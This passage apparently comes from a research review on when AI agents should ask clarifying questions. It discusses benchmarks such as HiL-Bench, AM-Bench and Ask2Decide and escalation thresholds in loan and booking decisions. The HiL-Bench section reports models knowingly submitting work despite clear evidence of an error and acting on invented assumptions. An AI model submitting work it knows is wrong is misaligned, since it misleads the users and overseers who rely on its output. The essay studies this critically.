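| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the policy did worse than never asking. A policy that asks only when a question has positive value can't do worse on average than acting at once if its estimates are accurate. So unless the result was bad luck, the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. Lin and colleagues report a similar weakness in agents that worked for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

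The method is also short-sighted, because it assumes that the agent will act right after the next answer. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right 1% of the time. One yes-or-no question, however good, raises that only to 2%, a gain of 0.01 points. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05 points, an agent using the method wouldn't ask even one. Yet seven good questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35, leaving a net score of 0.65.

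#### Open questions and later corrections

Dong and colleagues used a prepared set of questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have the model write both the possible intents and the questions. They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where an agent might have to prepare an omelet without knowing that the user wants non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. It also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points, but it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. Without those examples, it roughly matched that agent with one eleventh of the questions.

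An assistant can also get missing information by answering an ambiguous question, if the user can easily correct the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this possibility in the value of acting. When they allowed corrections in a question-answering task, their policy asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This works for a draft answer but not for the email to Sam, because the assistant can't take it back.

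#### Missing details in a tool call

For tool calls, an agent can use the tool's list of settings to calculate how much a question would help. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) treats every allowed value of a missing setting as equally likely. Suppose a hotel booking is missing the room type, which has four options, and the breakfast choice, which has two. An agent that guesses both has a one in eight chance of being right. Asking about the room raises that to one in two, while asking about breakfast raises it only to one in four, so the agent should ask about the room first.

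Suri and colleagues tested their method on requests for travel bookings, stock trades, vehicle controls, documents and files. On ambiguous requests, GPT-4o using the method got 59.7% of the tool calls right with an average of 1.39 questions. The best alternative, a prompt that included the tools' settings, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. But the method asked an average of 1.08 questions even when the request already contained everything the agent needed.

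The method defines utility as the probability that the whole call is right, so an error about breakfast counts as much as an error about the city. It penalizes only repeated questions about a setting, not the first. An operator who cares about the severity of errors or the user's time would have to add them to the calculation.

The same measure of certainty can also guide training. Suri and colleagues used it to reward small models more for correct tool calls made with high certainty and for questions asked when certainty was low. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 36.5% to 65.2% accuracy in choosing whether to ask a question, call a tool, decline or answer directly.

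### Planning when a person holds the missing facts

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which software can calculate exactly how much most missing facts matter. It is built from 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending candy. The agent gets a short request, incomplete records and an optimization program. It can also question an operator who knows the missing facts, such as a truck breakdown that morning, but who answers only questions about specific objects. Asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" may reveal a new deadline, but asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

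#### How much a fact matters

Tang and colleagues give each plan a loss, which measures how much worse it is than the best possible plan. A plan that costs 20% more than necessary has a loss of 0.2, and no loss can be higher than 1. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The value of a fact is the smallest worst-case loss the agent can guarantee without knowing whether the fact is true.

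Suppose route A costs $100 but is impossible if a road is closed, while route B costs $120 and always works. If an agent doesn't know whether the road is closed, choosing route A risks failure, which counts as a loss of 1. Choosing route B risks a loss of at most 0.2, because B costs 20% more than necessary if the road is open. Knowing whether the road is closed is therefore worth 0.2. Unlike the value in the email example, this measure doesn't require the probability that the road is closed.

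A fact can be bad news without changing the best decision. In the candy task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so an agent should ask about that price.

The value of a missing fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task with two vehicles, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride is worth nothing to the first agent but 0.141 to one that knows all the other missing facts. An agent that rates each fact separately could therefore overlook the ride limit.

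Tang and colleagues also added decoys, facts that are similar to the important ones but don't change the best plan. In the same task, vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, but the best plan already gets it back in time.

#### What the agents found out

Four models each planned every task once with all the facts and once with some missing. Their plans were infeasible on 5% to 28% of tasks when they had all the facts, compared with 58% to 98% for their first plans when they had to ask for the missing facts. The table shows the share of relevant facts and decoys that each model learned before its first plan, and the average loss of its plans.

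| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned | Decoys learned | Loss with all facts | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

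GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from missing information. GLM asked very few questions. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys, a small difference with overlapping margins of error at one run per task. The difference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

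Learning a decoy isn't always a mistake, because the agent may not know in advance which facts matter. Questions also carried no penalty within the limit of 15 operator messages. The bigger problem is that the agents planned with about half or more of the relevant facts still missing. They could have used the optimization program to choose better questions. For each vehicle, an agent could solve the problem with an earlier return time and ask about that vehicle only if the plan changes. Tang and colleagues propose ranking questions this way but have not tested it.

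The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which lowered the loss for all four models. GLM's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it asked almost nothing, because an agent can learn from a rejection that something is wrong and sometimes what it is. A test that scores only the final plan would therefore miss much of the failure to ask. Tang and colleagues simulated the operator with a language model they had calibrated on 79 sessions with 19 people. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an uncalibrated simulated operator.

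### Not noticing how much is missing

An agent can fail because it doesn't notice that information is missing, asks the wrong question or doesn't use the answer. The final result alone often can't show which of these happened, and a lucky guess can hide all three. On the medical benchmark MediQ, a 30-billion-parameter model chose the right answer in roughly 60% to 70% of cases from the incomplete initial information, without asking any questions.

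Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, therefore check separately whether the facts a model has collected are enough to determine the answer. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They grade most of these problems by the number of facts a model needs to be sure of solving them. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. To be sure of identifying it, the model needs three facts: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. One question is enough if the animal has gills, because only the shark does, but identifying the others takes more.

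In the logic problems, models claimed that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases, but they often underestimated how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too low about four times as often as too high. An agent that expects to need one fact may stop after one answer, and Huang and colleagues found that models often stopped too early.

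More reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this. In question-answering tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers improved little. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out an answer rather than to check whether it had enough information.

### Asking the wrong question

Models also often fail to identify which facts are missing. On logic problems with two missing facts, Gemini 3 Flash selected exactly the right pair 22% of the time, and 34.5% of the time when it was told that two were missing. The models that Huang and colleagues tested with all the facts solved 80% to 100% of the problems, so the logic itself was not the main difficulty.

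A poor first question does little harm if the agent keeps asking. Huang and colleagues compared runs where the first question was useful with runs where only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the two groups ended with enough information at rates within five percentage points of each other. On problems with three missing facts, the number of questions a model asked predicted its success, but the quality of its first few questions no longer did.

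#### Following a clinical guideline

In medicine, the right next question often depends on the last answer. A guideline for pelvic pain, for instance, first distinguishes acute from chronic pain, because that determines which examination comes next. Huang and colleagues turned 59 such decision trees from clinical textbooks and guidelines into 1,595 tasks. Each task leaves out the last one to four findings on the path to a recommendation. The model receives the earlier findings and a list of possible questions, including irrelevant ones from other trees, but not the tree. Unlike the DDXPlus tests described earlier, these tasks have a known correct order of questions.

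Models gave the right recommendation more often when they asked questions in the guideline's order, even among runs where they obtained every necessary finding. The difference was larger when more findings were missing and the list had more irrelevant questions. The share of necessary findings a model obtained was the best predictor of success, and question order was generally the second best.

Asking in the wrong order may not cause the wrong recommendations, because a model that knows the guideline is more likely both to ask in the right order and to interpret the findings correctly. When Huang and colleagues provided all the decision trees word for word, accuracy rose substantially but was still not perfect, so missing medical knowledge explains much of the difficulty but not all of it. Some of the errors came from the simulated patient, which clearly matched the model's question to the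 wrong finding in 7% of 200 manually checked replies. For example, it treated a question about the type of hair loss as one about its duration.

### Not using the answer

Good questions don't help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the answers. Huang and colleagues isolated this failure with the game of 20 Questions by giving different models the same completed dialogue and asking each to name the target. Stronger models named it correctly more often.

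Complete games show a similar difference. In one set of games about common animals, places, foods and objects, each question removed an expected 17% of the remaining uncertainty on average when Gemini 3 Flash asked it, and 18% when GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did. Yet Gemini named the target in 46% of its games and GPT-OSS-20B in 21%.

An operator can look for this failure by rerunning unsuccessful cases with all the necessary facts in the first message. If the agent still fails, better questions won't help, and it needs a stronger model or a better procedure for using what it learns. If it succeeds, the operator can check its questions to see whether it stopped asking too early or asked about facts that didn't matter.

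## Coding and database agents with missing requirements

Programmers often find out that a requirement is missing only after they have read the code or started to change it. For example, a programmer asked to add a warning whenever a program uses an outdated function may discover only later that nobody has decided what the warning should contain. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice such gaps partway through a task and ask about them.

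### Planted gaps and a strict helper

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and require the agent to fix or extend a real software project. The other half come from the benchmark BIRD and require it to answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. Specialists rewrote each task to introduce gaps, usually three to five per task, for a total of 1,131.

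About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

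Every gap had to be realistic, make a correct solution impossible, and have one exact answer that the agent could neither find in the files nor guess. The specialists ruled out answers that were common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer would guess them.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. A language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the prepared answer. Otherwise, it receives the reply "irrelevant question". A very broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer about only one.

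In a comparison with human judgments, this simulated colleague recognized 91% of the valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asks four valid questions gets all four answers on the first try about 69% of the time. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection lowers its score.

### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions on two measures. Precision is the share of its questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

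Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5 = 80% and its precision is 4/50 = 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

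But Ask-F1 can rank agents in the wrong order if the operator cares most about finished work. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two good questions and then stops gets 67%, although it can't solve the task. An agent that asks ten questions and resolves all four gaps can solve it but gets only 57%. Unlike the cost rule in the first section, Ask-F1 can't be adjusted for how bad an error is compared with a question.

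The table shows the results for four models from early 2026. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
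| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on both kinds of task when it had to ask for missing information, but its pass rate was still 51 points lower on database tasks and 60 points lower on software tasks than when it had full information. Trinh and colleagues suggest that recall was lower on software tasks because models know so many common programming patterns that they use one to fill a gap without noticing the gap. Models have fewer such patterns to use when a database question depends on a company's own definitions.

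The pass rates fell so far partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it resolves all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks.

This also makes a single answer almost useless by itself, so an agent using the policy that Dong and colleagues tested, which considers only the benefit of the next question, would never start asking.

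### Noticing a gap and submitting anyway

The GPT models seldom asked. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.0 question per database task and 1.5 per software task, although the tasks had nearly four gaps on average. When these models failed, they had usually acted on a wrong assumption. In one task, according to the database notes, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production version, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to find "stable economic conditions". In another, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

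Claude Opus 4.6 asked more often, but on software tasks it asked 4.7 questions per task and only about a quarter of them were about missing information. It was also the only model to state outright that a task was impossible, but it sometimes submitted a result anyway, including an empty one on one database task.

Trinh and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failures by type. One group covers runs where the agent pursued the wrong goal, invented something or knowingly submitted bad work. Among Claude's database failures in this group, it submitted its work despite clear evidence of an error in nine of 20 cases (45%) when it had nobody to ask and eight of 20 (40%) when it could ask. When the other models could ask, GPT-5.3-Codex did the same in 12 of 34 cases and Gemini in 11 of 35. This behavior resembles the finding on tool calls that a model's hidden states can contain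 a signal that it needs a tool, yet this signal does little to trigger a call.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often stalled on database tasks when it had nobody to ask, exploring the data without ever running the decisive query. It rarely did this when it could ask someone. The sample sizes reported by Trinh and colleagues imply that stalls fell from 28 to 3 and wrong tool calls from 19 to 14. If both samples cover the same number of tasks, as they appear to, Gemini made fewer errors of both kinds, even though wrong calls rose from 38% to 82% of its tool failures, the change that Trinh and colleagues emphasize.

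### Why the agent has to look around first

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and let it ask questions, but gave it no access to the database or its documentation. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. The agent had to see the tables or the business rules before it could notice most of the missing facts and ambiguities.

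An agent would therefore miss most of these gaps if it used only the request to decide whether to ask, or if it asked all its questions before starting work. It has to reconsider whether to ask as it learns more.

### Newer models and commercial coding agents

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder scored highest at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%.

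These scores are probably pass rates over three attempts, though the leaderboard does not label them. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard, compared with a combined 24% in the original study. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores about 15 points higher on the leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 scores nearly the same in both. Scale Labs does not explain the difference, so it is safer to compare models within the leaderboard than across the two sources. The best Claude score on the leaderboard is now double that of Opus 4.6.

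Missing information still makes tasks harder for strong models. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.0% on HiL-Bench, but Scale Labs lists it at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the agent doesn't have to ask for missing requirements. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks and agent software.

A score over three attempts also doesn't show how often a single attempt fails. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of resolving each of a task's four gaps, it has a 41% chance of succeeding in a single attempt and a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in three, which is about the same as Muse Wonder's score. Muse Wonder's real single-attempt rate is probably higher than 41%, because some tasks are easy on every attempt and others are hard on every attempt, but a user who runs the agent once should still expect a lower success rate than the leaderboard score.

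The software around the model also affects the results. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents with their default settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. In the original study's research software, GPT-5.5 had passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 had passed 15% and 39%. The commercial agents did poorly partly because some of them discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

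Stronger instructions helped Codex more than Claude Code. When told that it must ask questions or it would fail, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt and passed 53% of the tasks. Claude Code passed only 12% with the same change. Removing a clause that let it skip a question if it could find the answer in the code had a larger effect on Claude Code, whose best result was 15%.

All of these tasks require questions, so the experiment can't show how many needless questions the same instructions would cause when a request is complete.

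### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the planted gaps:

- A question that targets a gap earns 0.3.
- An irrelevant question, or one about a gap that the agent has already resolved, loses 0.1.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of the gaps that it found.

In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage, or 0.55 in total. The reward therefore favors asking whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. This threshold is low, but it still discourages asking about everything. The agent that asked 50 questions in a task with five gaps would earn 1.2 for the four questions that found gaps and 0.8 for coverage, but lose 4.6 for the other 46 questions, ending at −2.6.

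They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. *HiL-Bench* plots the results:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind | Pass rate before and after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% → 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% → 7% |

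The pass rates rose even though the reward does not depend on whether the final solution works. But with 30 test tasks of each kind, the gains amount to passing about four more database tasks and two more software tasks. The evidence that the questions improved is stronger, because each task contains several gaps to ask about.

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The results also fit a simpler explanation. Every task in both domains lacks some information and provides the same helper, so the model may have learned mainly that asking helps in this setting. A test on complete tasks could distinguish the two explanations, since a model with the general skill wouldn't ask for help on them.

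Calculating the reward also requires a list of the gaps in each task. People wrote these lists for HiL-Bench and checked them in five or six rounds of review, but ordinary programming requests don't come with such a list.

### How the choice of tasks affects the benefit

HiL-Bench kept a task only if the models used for screening passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model had to reach a pass rate close to 90% when given all the answers. With these filters, an agent can't pass by luck, and a failure is less likely to come from weak programming. But the filters also guarantee that the measured benefit of asking will be high. The gap of 51 to 81 points between the two pass rates applies to requests that the specialists made unsolvable on purpose, so developers can't use it to infer how much their own agents would gain.

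A study with easier gaps found a much smaller effect. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed information from tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), which summarizes the revised version of that paper, lists these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 54.8% |
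| Incomplete request, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete request, with a separate agent that looks for gaps | 69.4% |
| Complete request | 70.4% |

Perfect information added only 15.6 points here because the agent could already solve most of the tasks. It may have solved some of them from memory, since Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified on the grounds that leading models have memorized many of its problems. The effect was far larger on ClarEval, a set of short programming problems described in the same summary, where accuracy fell from 89% to 9% when the instructions were ambiguous. The benefit of asking therefore depends heavily on what the researchers remove.

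In the best setup that Edwards and Schuster tested, one agent edits the code while another follows the work and looks for missing information. This setup recovered nearly all of the loss and asked selectively. It asked nothing on 31% of the tasks and solved 77% of those, about as many as the agent that could not ask. It solved 66% of the tasks where it did ask, while the agent that could not ask solved about 44% of them, judging from the totals. Each additional solved task took about 14 questions.

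The revised version of *Ask or Assume?* extends the result to open models. Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the tasks in this setup, but it asked questions on 87% of the tasks and asked about 3.6 times as many questions in total.

HiL-Bench can't measure this kind of selectiveness because all 300 of its tasks have gaps, so an agent that always asks something is always right to ask. Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions within those tasks, but its recall is undefined for a task without gaps. Matsnev avoided this problem by leaving half of the requests complete.

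### Missing goals, context and rules

Agents respond differently to different kinds of missing information. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or reporting on access logs. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a rule is either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the complete version specifies an exact line count, the version with an ambiguous goal specifies a "suitable" summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not the result to produce.

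They ran five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by managing its context and tool calls. They made three attempts per combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the average results. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the work and follows the rules of the complete version, whether or not it could see them.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
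|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous rule | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing rule | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took every run in which an agent asked for information and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This is optimistic because it assumes that one request brings back everything that was missing. Even so, average success over the six incomplete versions would rise only from 19.7% to 28.6%, about a sixth of the way to the 76.5% for complete tasks. The gain is small because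 the agents rarely asked. They did so in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

Asking would help most when the goal is missing, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask. Missing context is less obvious, and agents often searched for it instead of asking. In those runs, they used about 67,000 more tokens on average than on complete tasks, but succeeded no more often than when the rules were ambiguous.

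Missing rules are the hardest to notice. When a rule was removed from the request, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete requests, but every finished run broke the removed rule. In a scheduling task, the rule would have barred the agent from certain material. It seems harsh to count this as the agent's error, since nothing in the request suggested that the rule existed. A cautious agent could still check with the user before opening sensitive files, which is closer to asking for permission than to asking for a missing fact.

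Agents don't seem to become much more careful when an action could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests in which commercial coding agents received vague instructions for running and maintaining software systems. The tests varied how clear the intention was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how much an action could affect. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and signs that an action could have wide consequences had only a weak effect.

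AM-Bench also shows that results on complete requests do not reliably predict results on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth of the five models on incomplete ones. The best harness also depends on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Operators therefore need to test the exact combination of model and harness they will use.

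Results also varied a lot between attempts at the same task. Averaged over the five models, agents in the Codex harness succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 36.1% of the incomplete tasks, but in all three on only 9.7%.

### When the answer arrives

The same answer can be worth less later in a task, because the agent may already have built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a table of calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They propose an upper limit on the value of a late answer:

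value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C),

where C is the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on the missing fact. If 60% of them did, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed information from tasks and supplied it automatically after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the agent usually needs with a complete request. The agent could not ask for the information, so its ability to notice a gap did not affect the results. The experiment covers 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks with various online tools (from the MCP-Atlas benchmark) and on software tasks (from SWE-Bench Pro).

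| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, software tasks | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, software tasks | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

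In the tool tasks, an answer about the goal had lost three quarters of its value by 30% of the way through the task. In the software tasks, it still kept about two thirds of its value at 90%, and answers about data sources, rules and context given that late also led to better results than no answer. These software results contradict Gulati and colleagues' own conclusion that any answer after the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer.

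A likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code, whereas the formula assumes that it can't undo earlier steps. The software results are also noisy because they come from only 18 incomplete tasks. Agents that learned the data source at the 10% point even did better than those that knew it from the start, which is probably luck. Some of the tasks normally take a single step, so all five times are the same for them, and this makes the decline look flatter than it is. Late answers still waste work. At the 10% point, agents on software tasks had taken an average of 0.7 steps that a fully informed agent did not take, and at the 90% point they had taken 10.4.

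When agents could choose whether to ask, they often asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 still succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%. Agents often fail these office tasks even with complete information, so the success rates are of little use for judging the questions.

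An agent that asks before exploring will miss most gaps, as the drop in recall from 61% to 11% shows, but one that waits too long has to redo work. Reading files and tables commits the agent to very little, so a sensible order is to explore, ask, and only then edit or send anything. Some questions will still come up during editing. In Edwards and Schuster's two-agent setup, 42% of Claude's questions came early in the task and 43% in the middle. When a single agent did both jobs, 44% of its questions came late, and it solved fewer tasks.

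## Loan, booking and moderation decisions with a stated cost of error

A coding agent seldom knows how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with the bother of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied simpler decisions, where they could state that comparison in the prompt. Eight models made yes-or-no predictions, then chose whether to act on each one or escalate it, which here means deferring the whole decision to a person.

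The cases come from four sets of records. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan application, whether crowd workers had labeled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. A loan case might describe an applicant who wants $12,000 to consolidate debts, has been employed for five years and has a credit score of 712.

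Nobody answered the escalated cases, so the study's cost calculation assumes that the person would always be right. This is more realistic for some of these tasks than for others. Users know which film they prefer, and a lender can decide on a loan, but a hotel manager who receives an escalated booking doesn't know whether the guest will cancel.

### Separating caution from self-knowledge

A model that rarely escalates may overestimate its accuracy, or it may estimate its accuracy correctly and accept a high risk of error. To separate the two, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models an accuracy figure with each case. The exchange had two turns:

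1. The model read the case and a statistic from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by their features. For example, the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction.
2. The model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

The statistic varied with the features of the case, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to these points to find the model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how bad an error would have to be, compared with an escalation, for that threshold to be right under the rule for a perfect helper.

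| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Suppose an error is four times as bad as an escalation. If the models are right on 60% of a group of cases, acting alone does 1.6 times as much harm on average as escalating, but GPT-5-mini would still act alone on most of those cases. If the models are right on 85%, acting alone does 0.6 times as much harm, but GPT-5-nano would still escalate most of the cases.

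A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. So an operator can't infer one model's threshold from another in the same family. Both Llama models escalated readily, so family may have some influence, but eight models are too few to tell.

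The thresholds are rough because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. A threshold over 100% means only that the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at 100% accuracy.

The threshold can also change with the subject. In another test, models predicted whom survey respondents would save in an unavoidable car accident. Qwen3.5-9B was right in 61% of these cases, above its usual threshold, but escalated 68% of them. Without a stated cost, a model may infer from the subject how serious an error would be.

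The wording of the prompt matters too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o had an implicit confidence threshold of about 77% for answering factual multiple-choice questions, but the prompt told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer them all.

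Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence directly affects a model's choice to answer or decline. They shifted the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B toward patterns typical of low or high confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift toward low confidence and 7% with the strongest toward high confidence. Models therefore use something like a confidence threshold, though not necessarily the one the operator needs.

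### Overconfidence and offsetting errors

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the statistic to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30% of cases without the statistic and also 30% when the statistic indicates 85% accuracy, they infer that its estimate is 85%.

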